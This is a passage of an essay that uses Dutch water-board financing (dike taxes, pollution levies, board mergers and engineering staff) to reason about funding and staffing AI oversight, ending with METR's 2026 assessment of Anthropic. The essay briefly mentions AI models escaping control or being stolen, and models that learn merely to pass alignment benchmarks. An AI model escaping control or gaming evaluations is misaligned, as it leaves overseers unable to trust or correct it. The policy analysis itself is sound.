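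The boards kept most of their dikes, and the state also began to subsidise the maintenance of flood defences, in 1969 along the main rivers, around the IJsselmeer and behind the new dams, and in 1971 on the coast. The state paid for the country's most famous flood defences from the general budget because the earmarked tax could not cover them. The water boards therefore don't prove that the protected can always pay for their own protection.

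### Borrowing, and sharing the cost of stronger dikes

After the war the boards could borrow only at high interest, which made large works even harder to pay for. They founded their own bank, the Nederlandse Waterschapsbank, to lend to them at low rates. Havekes and van Dam date its founding to 1964, but the bank gives 1954, the year after the flood.

An agreement in 2011 made the boards contribute again to strengthening primary flood defences, which the state had been paying for in full. The boards now pay half of the cost. Most of this half comes from a common fund that every board pays into, including boards with few weak dikes of their own. The rest, about a tenth of a project's cost, comes directly from the board that carries out the project. The fund spreads costs among the 21 boards, roughly as pooling once did among the villages along one dike. Paying a tenth directly gives each board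 a reason to watch the cost of its own projects.

### The bill in 2026

In 2026 the boards will charge €4.6 billion in taxes, according to *Waterschapsbelastingen 2026*, the yearly tax report of their association. That is 8 percent more than in 2025 and more than double the €2.0 billion of 2006, though still only 1.2 percent of the country's total tax burden. The average bills vary a great deal:

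| Who pays | Average bill in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person living alone in a rented home | €213 | +4.9% |
| Family in its own home worth €370,000 | €511 | +6.9% |
| Hotel in premises worth €1.3 million | €1,325 | +7.4% |
| Farm with 60 hectares | €6,470 | +9.7% |
| Nature reserve of 1,000 hectares | €7,331 | +4.2% |
| Food factory in premises worth €13.5 million | €30,860 | +7.5% |

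When the boards set these rates, forecasters expected prices to rise by only 2.3 percent. Even so, the bills take a small part of most incomes. In a letter to the Senate, *Toezeggingen waterschapsbelastingen*, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2025) estimated that water taxes took 0.9 percent of a homeowning family's disposable income, and 1.4 percent in the most expensive district.

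The tax that landowners once paid almost alone now falls mainly on households. Households paid an estimated €1,847 million, or 82 percent, of the €2,253 million that the water system levy raised in 2025. Farms paid about €191 million and other businesses about €175 million.

The ministry justifies the levy with two principles. Under the solidarity principle, all inhabitants pay, because everyone gains from being able to live and work in the district. Under the benefit principle, those who gain more, such as property owners, pay more.

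It is hard to tell whether each group's share of the levy matches its benefit. When senators asked what each group gained, the ministry described the benefits but gave no amounts. Farmers depend on the boards for drainage, irrigation and protection from salt, yet they pay about a twelfth of the levy. In the 1960s, the government also struggled to put a figure on each board's interest in the Delta Works. The benefit principle seems more useful for deciding who should pay than how much they should pay.

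A law of 10 February 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, is meant to match owners' shares of the costs more closely to the benefits they receive. Until then, boards divided costs among the owners of buildings, farmland and nature reserves according to the economic value of their property. Now the shares depend on the character of the district and how the board works there.

The law also introduced separate rates for homes and other buildings, because the homeowners' share had been growing. According to *Hoeveel belasting ga ik betalen in 2026?*, a taxpayer page from HDSR, the water board around Utrecht, all buildings used to be taxed at the same percentage of their value, and homes had gained value faster than business premises.

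Suppose the homes in a district are worth €100 million, the business premises are worth the same, and the board needs €100,000 from them. Each group pays half. If the homes then rise in value by 50 percent and the premises do not, the board can raise the same amount at a lower rate, but the home owners now pay €60,000 and the businesses €40,000, although the board still does the same work for both.

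HDSR now charges 0.02261 percent of the value of a home and 0.02496 percent of the value of other buildings. A family in a home worth €370,000 pays about €84 for the home, €127 as residents and €235 for sewage treatment, a total of €446. Landowners pay €120.61 per hectare of farmland and €5.00 per hectare of nature reserve.

Opponents of equal rates had always warned that a new division of costs would raise some bills and lower others, and the new law did. The bill for the same model farm fell by 10.6 percent in one district and rose by 40.2 percent in another. Bills for homeowning families changed much less, from a fall of 1.8 percent to a rise of 11.5 percent.

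The boards plan to invest €3.3 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, including €1.29 billion in sewage treatment and €1.23 billion in flood defences. They borrow this money and add the interest and repayments to the yearly taxes, so that people pay for a pumping station during the years they benefit from it.

Larger bills are coming. Van den Dikkenberg (2026) reported in November, in *Waterschappen willen miljarden investeren*, that the boards have to rebuild 56 sewage plants in the next twelve years, partly to meet new European rules, at a cost of €22 billion. That is about €1.8 billion a year. He thinks it very doubtful that the boards can spend so much in time, because limits on nitrogen emissions hold up building projects and construction firms are short of staff.

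### The call to double water spending

On 7 September 2026 Co Verdaas, the delta commissioner, gave the cabinet a review of the country's long-term water plans. He is in charge of the national programme for flood safety, fresh water and climate adaptation. The Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year on these areas, about 1 percent of its gross domestic product. This has to rise to at least 2 percent, and even that would not prevent all the damage from climate change, according to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

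Part of the money would go to new pumps at IJmuiden, on the coast west of Amsterdam, which would cost around €2 billion. The review also recommends starting now to prepare a replacement for the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. The reason, according to the official announcement, Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), is that the climate is changing faster than planners had foreseen. Some farmers will have to accept saltier ground, and the rivers will need more room.

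The boards could not raise this money alone. Another €11 billion a year would more than triple their taxes, which already include the sewage levy. Much of it would probably have to come from the national budget, where water spending competes with everything else the state pays for.

An exchange in Parliament the following month illustrated that competition. Kostić, a member, asked the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, about a decision to take money from a programme for the country's large waters starting in 2033 and to shift €567 million to repairing concrete infrastructure. Karremans (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić*, replied that it had been clear for years that maintaining the infrastructure needed considerably more money. He may well be right, but the large-waters programme had no income of its own.

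A water board's earmarked tax is safe from such a decision, but the board also faces strict rules. Van der Veeren and Keijser (2011) explain in *Financing Water Resources Management in the Netherlands* that the levies must cover a board's costs without exceeding them, and that no other fund makes up a loss. A board may not even move money between its sewage levy and its water system levy.

Even with an earmarked tax, board members still have to weigh safety against clean water, sustainability and the size of the bill. Earmarking also doesn't help when there are too few taxpayers. In 1960 the polders had an earmarked tax too, and their landowners could hardly afford it.

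### Who would pay for protection from AI

Under the benefit principle, the people who would suffer if the protection failed should pay for it. The worst AI disasters could harm anyone in any country, so the principle supports general taxation in many countries at once.

As the danger spread beyond individual polders, the Dutch made more people pay for protection. Inland landowners began to pay, then the owners of buildings, then every resident, and the whole nation paid for the Delta Works. But each of these steps needed an authority above the people who were reluctant to pay. Provinces merged polders and Parliament extended the tax. States have no government above them that could make them contribute to AI oversight.

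A country deciding on its own will tend to pay too little to reduce AI risk. Suppose a programme of AI testing costs 10 million euros and spares the world an expected 100 million in damage. A country that would suffer a twentieth of the damage gains only 5 million, so it has no reason to pay for the programme alone. A country that would suffer a quarter gains 25 million and should go ahead even if nobody else contributes. So a few large, rich countries have a reason to start without waiting for the rest, although they too would spend less than the world needs.

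A treaty on AI oversight could divide the cost by benefit and ability to pay, as the Dutch bill of 1963 tried to do. The Dutch bargaining took five years and ended when the party with the most money paid for everything, partly because this was simpler. The richest party could also end up paying for all of AI oversight, and that might be the fastest way to get it.

Some countries would be in the position of the calamitous polders. If a government cannot afford to inspect a data centre on its own territory, other countries are exposed too, at least to harms that depend on the weakest link. Richer countries that paid for the inspectors would be protecting themselves, as the inland polders were when they finally contributed to the sea dike.

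The case for an earmarked tax is stronger for AI oversight than for dikes. An overseer that has helped to prevent every disaster has little to show for its money, so a finance minister who needs savings will be tempted to cut its budget. A government could also use the yearly budget to punish an overseer for an unwelcome finding about an important company. An income reserved by law would protect it from both.

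The Dutch tax also needs a district with fixed borders and a register of every house and field, its value and its owner. Because land can't be moved, the board can collect even from people who resent the bill. This part of the transfer test is easier to pass within one country than it seems, because tax offices already know nearly everyone who would benefit from AI oversight, and a government could reserve a small share of an existing tax to fund it.

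The condition fails across borders, because no register covers the people of all countries and no office could collect from them. A share of income tax set aside for an AI overseer would also be easier to abolish than a water board's levy. A Dutch family gets a bill from a separate authority for a dike it can see, whereas most taxpayers would not notice the share that went to the overseer, so few would object if a later government ended it.

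Investors in AI companies would also raise the argument about land prices. They bought their shares at prices that presumably reflect an expectation of light rules, so a new charge on the companies would cost them money, just as equal rates cost inland landowners money. Their complaint would be partly fair too, and each year of delay would add to the number of people who could make it.

Secure funding alone would not be enough, as the water boards may find with their sewage plants. An AI overseer would have to compete with developers for the same small group of specialists, and developers can pay far more.

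Under the benefit principle, an AI developer would also pay about as much as a supermarket chain or shipping line of its size, since all three stand to lose about as much in a catastrophe. That would be odd, given that the developer creates the hazard.

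## How polluting industry was charged

The benefit principle also gives an odd result when a factory pollutes a river. If a tannery pollutes the water upstream of a brewery, the brewery would pay most of the cost of cleaning the river, because it needs clean water and the tannery does not. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution pays to prevent it or clean it up, so the tannery would pay.

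A tannery that pays for each kilogram of waste can lower its bill by discharging less, whereas a landowner who pays for a dike according to the value of his land cannot lower his by being careful.

### A task the boards did not want

Towns built the first Dutch sewage plants. From the 1930s, some people argued that one plan for a whole district would work better than scattered local plants and would let towns share the cost. Two water boards took on sewage treatment in 1950.

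The boards had hesitated for years because treatment was expensive and most boards were far too small to run a plant. They also followed the rule of "interest, pay, say", so polluters who paid would be entitled to seats beside the farmers who ran the boards. In the two boards that went ahead, municipal councils appointed representatives for households and the chambers of commerce appointed them for industry.

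A national law on surface water pollution, in force since 1970, made sewage a national task, gave the provinces responsibility for it and introduced a levy on discharges. Most provinces passed the work to existing water boards or set up separate purification boards, while Groningen, Friesland and Utrecht kept it for themselves. A few years later the responsible minister still doubted that sewage was an essential task for water boards, because polluters' interests were so different from those of people who wanted dry land. All the boards have managed both the quantity and the quality of water only since 2005.

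### From waste water to a tax bill

Bacteria that break down organic waste use up the oxygen in a river, and fish suffocate. The levy therefore depends mainly on how much oxygen a discharge would consume. One pollution unit is 54.8 kilograms of oxygen a year, or about 150 grams a day, according to Unie van Waterschappen's *Modelverordening zuiveringsheffing 2026*, a model bye-law that each board can adapt.

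Nobody measures what a household discharges. A person living alone pays for one unit and any larger household for three, as CBS's *Anti-pollution levy* (2008) explains. A large factory has to measure its waste water and apply this formula:

oxygen demand in kg per day = Q × (3 × TOC + 4.57 × (TNb − TON)) / 1000

Q is the volume of waste water in cubic metres. TOC is the organic carbon in it, and TNb − TON is the nitrogen that has not yet combined with oxygen, both in milligrams per litre. The factors 3 and 4.57 convert carbon and nitrogen into the oxygen needed to break them down. The 3 is an average ratio of oxygen to carbon. If the true ratio for a firm's waste is below 2.5, the firm can apply for a lower factor. If it is above 3.5, the board's tax official can impose a higher one. The firm pays for the research to support a lower factor, and the board pays for the research to support a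 higher one.

The table shows the bill for a hypothetical dairy near Utrecht, with and without its own treatment plant. The dairy discharges 500 cubic metres a day on 250 days a year, and the local board, HDSR, charges €78.48 per unit in 2026.

| | No treatment | Own treatment plant |
|---|---|---|
| Organic carbon | 600 mg/l | 120 mg/l |
| Nitrogen not yet combined with oxygen | 40 mg/l | 20 mg/l |
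| Oxygen demand per working day | 991 kg | 226 kg |
| Pollution units per year | 4,523 | 1,030 |
| Yearly levy | €355,000 | €81,000 |

Without treatment, the dairy pays about as much as 1,500 families. Its own treatment plant would save it €274,000 a year, so it should build one if owning and running it costs less than that. The dairy gains by removing any waste it can treat for less than €1.43 per kilogram of oxygen. The incentive varies by board. HHNK, north of Amsterdam, charges €89.00 per unit, which would raise the bill for the untreated waste to about €403,000.

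The dairy measures its own discharge, so the board must be able to trust its figures. The flow meter may be off by at most 5 percent, and it needs a check every year and an on-site calibration at least every three years. An automatic sampler collects the waste water, and staff fill bottles alternately for the dairy and the tax official, so that the official can test nearly identical water. If the dairy breaks the measuring rules, the official may estimate the discharge instead.

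Firms that discharge more have to measure more often. If the dairy's daily results typically varied by 40 percent around their average, it would have to sample on about 23 of its 250 working days. A dairy ten times as large would have to sample on all of them. Instead of sampling, firms with up to 1,000 units can usually multiply the water they take in by a standard coefficient. Very small firms pay for one unit or three, as households do.

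Boards can also charge for substances that do not use up oxygen. In the model bye-law, one unit is a kilogram of copper, lead or zinc, or 100 grams of mercury, arsenic or cadmium, which required a decision that the second group should count ten times as heavily as the first.

### How much of the clean-up the levy explains

The levy was meant only to raise money, not to change how factories behaved, and officials went on regulating polluters directly, as Hans Bressers of the University of Twente points out in *A comparison of the effectiveness of incentives and directives* (1988). Anyone who wanted to discharge into surface water had to get a permit and pay the levy, according to Bongaerts and Kraemer's *Permits and effluent charges in the water pollution control policies* (1989). Because the levy and direct regulation applied to the same firms, Bressers could compare them.

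He ran three statistical analyses, covering 1975 to 1980 according to a summary by Cihakova Aguilar, and asked water board experts to rate the policies. He concluded that the charges had had a "very remarkable effect" on industrial polluters. This is more convincing because the statistics and the experts agreed. But six years is a short period, and firms facing a rising levy often faced stricter permits at the same time, so statistics can only partly separate the effects of the two.

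Vollebergh and Dijk (2017), in *Taxes and fees of regional water authorities in the Netherlands*, looked at a longer period. Total emissions fell sharply until about 2000 while the levy rose, and firms increasingly built their own treatment plants to avoid paying. The evidence is a correlation, and they write only that the levy "seems to have contributed" to the fall. They also count 273 Dutch patents in water and waste-water management between 1977 and 2010, the fifth-highest number in the European Union. This is weak evidence of the levy's effect, because a country with so much water might have produced them anyway.

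A comparison of countries suggests that a high levy was not necessary to clean up the water. The European Environment Agency's *Effectiveness of urban wastewater treatment policies in selected countries* (2005) reports that Dutch discharges of organic matter to surface water had fallen by more than 90 percent. Discharges had fallen by as much in Denmark, which built notably more public treatment capacity per person, and in Estonia, which had only a modest levy and lost much of its heavy industry.

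The levy probably had its clearest effect on the cost of controlling water pollution. Dutch firms cut their waste at source, so the public had to build fewer treatment plants. The Netherlands spent 0.6 percent of GDP on controlling water pollution, compared with 0.8 percent in France, which had done less to meet the European rules. The study covers only six countries, and it also attributes the good results in Denmark and the Netherlands to clear lines of responsibility.

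Most pollution that did not leave through a pipe escaped the levy. Vollebergh and Dijk note that, apart from rules on manure, no policy specifically addressed pollution that washes off farmland, and farmers and others dispute whether they should pay for it.

### When polluters leave

A levy can raise less money if it succeeds in getting factories to discharge less. Suppose a board spends €78.5 million a year on treatment and its district discharges a million units, so the rate is €78.50 per unit. If factories then remove a tenth of the waste themselves and the board's costs stay the same, the rate has to rise to €87.22. Households pay the difference because they cannot build their own treatment plants. The model bye-law lets a board hold the rate down by using the levy to subsidise firms that stay connected.

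By 2012, households paid 74 percent of the treatment levy and businesses 26 percent. Since 2009, a separate levy has covered waste that goes straight into rivers and canals. It raises only about €9 million a year because such discharges have become rare. The much larger treatment levy now works mostly as a fee for a service. GWP's *Pollution charges*, a guide from an international network on water management, distinguishes such a fee from an effluent charge, which is meant to reflect the cost of the pollution to society.

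The ministry and the water boards' association commissioned a review of Dutch water governance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 2014 review found the water board model justified for floods but less suitable for sewage. The two tasks are paid for on different principles, and the best size for a sewage district often differs from the best size for a drainage district. The minister saw no reason to reorganise.

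The OECD's objection is about who should run the plants, not about the levy. This suggests that, for AI, the body that protects the public and the scheme that charges companies need not be modelled on the same Dutch institution.

### The argument for charging developers

Combining the Dutch levy with what is known about AI companies gives the following argument:

1. AI developers create a hazard and profit from it, as polluting factories do.
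2. A charge on the companies that create a hazard can pay for overseeing it.
3. Such a charge also rewards companies for making the hazard smaller.
4. The pollution levy is therefore a closer model for AI oversight than the dike tax.

AI developers resemble polluters, but the comparison is imperfect. A factory discharges its own waste, whereas a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is a separate person who chose to do harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025) respond with a precedent from nuclear power, where an operator remains liable for harm that others cause if it failed to take adequate security measures. They think AI companies should also stay responsible for harm done with their systems. That seems fair if a company could have prevented the misuse, but much harder to defend if it took every available precaution.

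Kierans and colleagues stress that a model could escape control or be stolen while the company is still developing it. A charge on sales would miss that risk, so a levy would have to cover development too.

A levy on AI developers would be an easy way to raise money, because only a few companies train the most capable models and testing them costs little compared with what these companies earn. It would also avoid the Dutch difficulty of registering every field and house. But the Dutch spend the proceeds of their pollution levy mostly on plants that remove pollution after factories have discharged it. An AI overseer could spend its levy on inspections and research into safeguards, but no amount of money would let it undo a pandemic.

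The weakest part of the argument is the reward for caution, because it depends on measurement. Twice as much organic waste needs about twice as much oxygen to break down, a treatment plant can remove most of it, and an official can check the amount by testing a water sample. AI danger has no agreed unit, and the worst harms would come from a single failure instead of building up gradually.

Overseers could charge for something they can measure, such as computing power. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But two developers that use the same amount of computing would pay the same, even if one tests its model for six months and the other for a week. The levy would be like charging the dairy for the milk it buys. A company could lower its bill by training a smaller model, but not by spending more on safeguards.

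An overseer could instead lower the charge for developers that pass an inspection, much as the dairy's bill falls when it treats its waste. This would work only as well as the inspections. The overseer would also need access to the same model that the developer tested, the equivalent of the second bottle.

Another problem is that charging for pollution also permits it. As long as the dairy pays, it may discharge waste into the sewer up to the limits of its permit. This is acceptable for milk waste, but a developer should not be able to buy the right to release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The Dutch used permits and the levy together, and for AI the permits would have to be the more important of the two. A levy could pay for the inspectors who decide whether to grant permits.

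### Who pays for AI oversight in 2026

Governments still fund most public oversight of frontier AI from general taxation, and they spend very little on it. Britain started its AI institute with £100 million in 2023, and the institute's budget for 2025–26 was about £66 million, or roughly £1 per inhabitant. The European Commission initially set aside €46.5 million for its AI Office. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dutch water boards will raise about €250 per inhabitant in 2026, although pumps, dikes and sewage plants cost far more than a staff of testers.

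New York has gone furthest towards charging developers. Its RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, places oversight in an office of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Large developers are to cover the new office's costs in a similar way. The fee does not depend on how dangerous a company's models are, so it does not reward caution.

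The EU's AI Act has no such fee for developers of general-purpose models. They can be fined up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but an overseer cannot plan its budget around fines. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income for their supervision. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and the EU's General Court annulled them in September 2025 because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. A fee is slower and more expensive to collect from companies that can afford to contest every detail.

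AI companies also fund some safety work directly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research. The evaluator METR has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Private funding can start quickly, but a company can withdraw it at any time, whereas a Dutch factory cannot choose to stop paying its pollution charge.

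The best-known proposal for a larger levy has a different purpose. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" to Axios, perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models. The government would redistribute the money, mainly to help people who had lost their jobs to AI.

### Insurance in place of a levy

If the law required developers to insure themselves against the damage they might cause, the government would not need to choose the unit. Insurers would have to judge how dangerous each company was, and a careful company should pay a lower premium.

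Kierans and colleagues propose a version based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents, which limits an operator's liability to the insurance available to the industry. They would offer a similar limit to AI developers that are certified by a federal body, with independent auditors checking their safety practices. They would prefer to make certification compulsory but expect the industry to block that, so they would use the limit on liability to encourage developers to get certified.

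The inducement has a drawback, which they partly acknowledge when they note that a limit on liability does not limit the damage. Suppose a developer has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing €100 billion of harm, an expected harm of €100 million a year. A safeguard that costs €30 million a year and halves the chance is worth buying, since it reduces the expected harm by €50 million a year. But if the law limits the developer's liability to €10 billion, the safeguard saves the company and its insurer only €5 million a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

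Even without the limit, the incentive would be too weak, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Insurers also have almost no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so they might charge everyone roughly the same, as a crude levy would, or refuse to sell cover. Audits would help them tell careful developers from careless ones, so the audits are probably the more valuable part of the proposal.

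The nuclear scheme also resembles Dutch pooling in that operators share large losses. Each American reactor operator buys its own insurance, but if an accident costs more than that covers, all the operators have to contribute. Together, the insurance and contributions could cover about $16 billion in 2024. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about the worst-run reactor in the country. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to report a careless rival, though they might also use the pool to keep small competitors out.

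### An overseer paid by the companies it oversees

An overseer that depends on developers for its income may hesitate to anger them. Fees from drug companies fund about two-thirds of the American Food and Drug Administration's human drugs programme, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. The fees paid for more staff and faster reviews, but critics have long argued that this funding makes the agency too attentive to the companies' wishes.

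The Dutch boards also came to depend on the polluters who paid them, and their rules gave those polluters seats. An AI overseer should not give developers seats, because a developer with a vote could help decide whether its own model was safe. It should still hear their objections, since they have a legitimate interest in how it inspects them. Parliament could set the fee by law so that the overseer never had to ask the companies for money.

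Dutch households are a less obvious safeguard. They pay about three-quarters of the treatment levy, so no factory can leave a water board badly short of money by moving away. AI oversight would have far fewer payers. If five developers shared the British institute's budget, each would pay about £13 million a year. If one then moved its business abroad, the institute would lose a fifth of its income or the other four would have to pay £16.5 million each. That is a small sum for such companies, but the threat to leave could still influence a government that wanted their investment. Paying part of the budget from general taxation, in line with the benefit principle, would weaken the threat.

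## How the boards came to employ engineers

A secure income helps an overseer only if the overseer can find and keep people who understand the danger. By the middle of the twentieth century, many Dutch water boards had a scale mismatch, meaning they were too small to pay for any of the expertise their task required.

Suppose a dike engineer costs €100,000 a year and can look after 100 kilometres of dike. A board with 100 kilometres would pay €1,000 per kilometre, while a board with five would pay €20,000 per kilometre for an engineer with almost nothing to do. Even a rich small board would hesitate to hire one. It could merge with its neighbours or share an engineer with them, but otherwise a farmer would judge the dike by eye.

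### Too many boards, too few engineers

Just before the flood of 1953, the Netherlands had nearly 2,670 water boards. Most looked after drainage or dikes in one small area, and about 140 existed only to pay for roads or bridges. Many had too little tax income to hire technical staff. More than 300 of them were in Zeeland, where the flood did some of its worst damage.

Havekes and van Dam argue that the boards had become too small for their tasks. When landowners founded the boards, the dikes were low and a village could look after them. The dikes later had to grow because the land sank, the inlets narrowed and farmers stopped accepting fields that flooded every winter, but the boards stayed as small as before.

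In 1953 the sea broke through in about 150 places. Some dikes were too low, and some sluice gates did not close properly. The storm warning service sent warnings by telegram and telephone, but many local officials had not signed up for them, and others were at parties that Saturday night.

But small boards were only part of the problem. Engineers at the ministry had known since the 1940s that the dikes in the region were too low, and had written reports proposing to raise them, but they got no political support. Several members of Parliament also pointed out that many dikes the state itself maintained had failed. Expert staff would have helped the boards see the danger, but the ministry's engineers already saw it and could not get the money to act.

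### From 2,670 boards to 21

The flood strengthened the case for larger boards. The state took over the repairs because neither the boards nor the provinces had enough technical staff to coordinate them, and the provinces began to make more use of their power to merge boards. Zuid-Holland had already started to set up a single board for each island's flood defences. Between 1953 and 1965, Zeeland created boards for whole islands that took on drainage as well as dikes.

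Sewage treatment sped up the mergers, because only a large board could afford a plant. By 2022 the country had 21 boards, and Zeeland had one.

Some farmers opposed mergers because they feared higher rates, paid staff and a loss of standing. Some board members objected because they took the abolition of their board as criticism of their work. Boards with low costs preferred to stay independent or to merge only with neighbours whose costs were just as low.

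These opponents were fairly easy to overrule in the 1950s and 1960s, when people still remembered the flood. The best-known spokesmen for the water boards worked for large boards or for a province, and they cared more about making the boards stronger than about saving the smallest ones.

The boards lost much of their local involvement when they merged. If each board in 1953 had only three members, about 8,000 people helped run them. Today's 21 general boards have between 378 and 630 seats in total. Farmers used to know the men who decided the water level in their ditches, but Havekes and van Dam write that nobody knew the candidates any longer in the merged boards.

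Critics of adding sewage treatment to the boards' drainage work also argued, again without success, that a board large enough to run sewage plants would be needlessly remote from landowners.

The Netherlands has not had a sea flood on the scale of 1953 since, but it is hard to say how much the mergers contributed, because the Delta Works and the state subsidies arrived in the same decades. Larger boards probably mattered most for maintenance and daily management, which dams cannot replace.

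### Who does the work now

The boards have about 14,000 employees in 2026, according to *Waterschapsbelastingen 2026*, up from 12,000 in their 2023 handbook. These employees make up about 1 percent of all Dutch public servants, and each board has almost 670 on average. The same workforce divided among the boards of 1953 would have averaged five people per board.

The Crown appoints the chair, but the law does not require the chair or the other members of the executive board to be engineers. The boards rely on their permanent staff for expertise, and the members decide what to spend and whom to charge.

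When the rivers are high, the staff cannot watch every kilometre of dike, so the boards call up dike watchers, many of them volunteers from nearby villages, who walk an assigned stretch by day and night. They look for cracks, slipping soil and water welling up on the land side. If that water carries sand, the river may be hollowing out the ground beneath the dike. A watcher has to recognise the sign and report it, and an engineer decides what to do about it, so a board can monitor its dikes with many watchers and only a few specialists.

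Even large boards share some of their experts. Their research foundation, STOWA, has a programme committee for each field of work, with about 11 to 15 water managers from the boards, Rijkswaterstaat and the provinces. Havekes and van Dam credit STOWA with developing Nereda, a method of cleaning sewage with a particular kind of bacteria. A committee of people who will use the research is likely to choose useful questions, but it may also keep choosing the same ones. STOWA's planning papers include advice to bring in younger staff, people from outside the water sector and foreign reviewers.

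The boards have a joint organisation for information technology, Het Waterschapshuis. Its 2026 budget is €47.6 million, or about €2.3 million per board.

Rijkswaterstaat forecasts storm surges and river levels for the whole country, since it would make little sense for each board to do this itself. Its staff also work with the boards' engineers in the joint programme for strengthening primary flood defences.

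### Money without builders

The boards plan and supervise large works but leave most of the building to contractors, who are short of workers. The doubts that van den Dikkenberg reported in November 2026 about the €22 billion programme for sewage plants come from a study by the Economisch Instituut voor de Bouw (EIB), a research institute for the construction industry. The boards' association and the builders' association commissioned the study to find out what the boards planned until 2045 and what those plans would require of the industry.

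The EIB expects construction to need about 73,000 new workers between 2027 and 2030 (Nieuws.nl, *EIB*, 2026). Schools and training courses should supply some 52,000, which leaves more than 21,000 to find elsewhere. The armed forces are competing for the same technicians, because the defence ministry wants to grow to 100,000 people by 2030. This competition affects civil engineering, which includes water works, the most. In the scarcest trades, being a few people short can delay a project.

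The shortage may turn out milder than this, because the EIB also expects manufacturing and retail to lose jobs and doubts that the armed forces will recruit everyone they want. Still, the boards have solved the scale mismatch inside their own offices and now face a shortage that mergers can't fix, because employers across the country want the same electricians.

### New Orleans after Katrina

Louisiana tried a different way of getting expertise into flood defence. When Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005, several local levee (dike) boards were responsible for maintaining the city's defences. The Orleans board also managed marinas and an airport, which critics saw as a distraction.

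In 2006 Louisiana's voters approved a constitutional amendment that put the levee districts around New Orleans under two regional authorities, one on each side of the Mississippi. State law also set qualifications for their members. On the eastern authority, five of the nine members had to be engineers or professionals in a related field such as hydrology, and two others needed ten years' experience in another profession. A committee nominated candidates and the governor appointed them.

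The reform dealt with only part of what had gone wrong. The US Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency with many engineers, had designed the canal floodwalls that collapsed before the water reached their tops. Better-qualified local boards might have asked the Corps harder questions, but the boards did not make the design mistake.

In 2013 the eastern authority sued 97 oil, gas and pipeline companies, arguing that their canals had destroyed wetlands that used to weaken storm surges. Governor Bobby Jindal opposed the suit and did not reappoint members who supported it. The state legislature passed a law meant to stop the suit, and a federal court later dismissed it. The members' qualifications gave weight to their argument but did not protect them from being replaced. An AI overseer led by experts would face the same risk if a government could replace them after an unwelcome finding.

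### Evaluators and the companies they test

Four conditions seem to have helped the Dutch boards use expert staff successfully. After the mergers, each board had enough income for a whole team. It could hire engineers at wages a public body can pay. Its inspectors had the right to go onto the dike, and engineers broadly agreed on how to tell a sound dike from a weak one.

The first condition is the easiest to meet for AI, at least in large countries. Testing models costs little compared with what governments spend on other safety agencies, and private funding is growing. METR's *Updates* report that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for about 140 evaluators for a year.

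Wages are a much bigger obstacle. The figures below come from 2025 and will have risen since, but the gap is unlikely to have closed:

| Body | Staff | Advertised pay for technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | over 100 technical staff | about £65,000 to £145,000 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | a small team | federal scale, which ended at about $195,000 |
| METR | a few dozen | roughly $250,000 to $450,000 |
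| Anthropic | more than 2,000 | often $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares |

A Dutch engineer who leaves a water board for a contractor probably gets a modest pay rise. An evaluator who leaves a government institute for an AI developer may double or triple their pay, and the shares could be worth more than the salary. Some people will accept the lower wage because they care about the work or want to see models before the public does. An institute can manage despite the pay gap if it expects staff to leave after a few years and always has newcomers in training, but with that turnover it cannot build up the decades of knowledge that a water board has about its own dikes.

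There is also no agreement on method. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks talk of auditing developers is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training merely taught the model to pass them. She wants the evidence made public so that standards can develop.

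### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Dutch landowners have to let dike inspectors walk the dikes, but an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission, an account on its systems and often an employee to explain what the data mean.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of how far permission goes. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help to build better models may move faster than anyone can check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As in its other evaluations, METR took no payment.

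The whole job took a little over half a person-year. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of it gave 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

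Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

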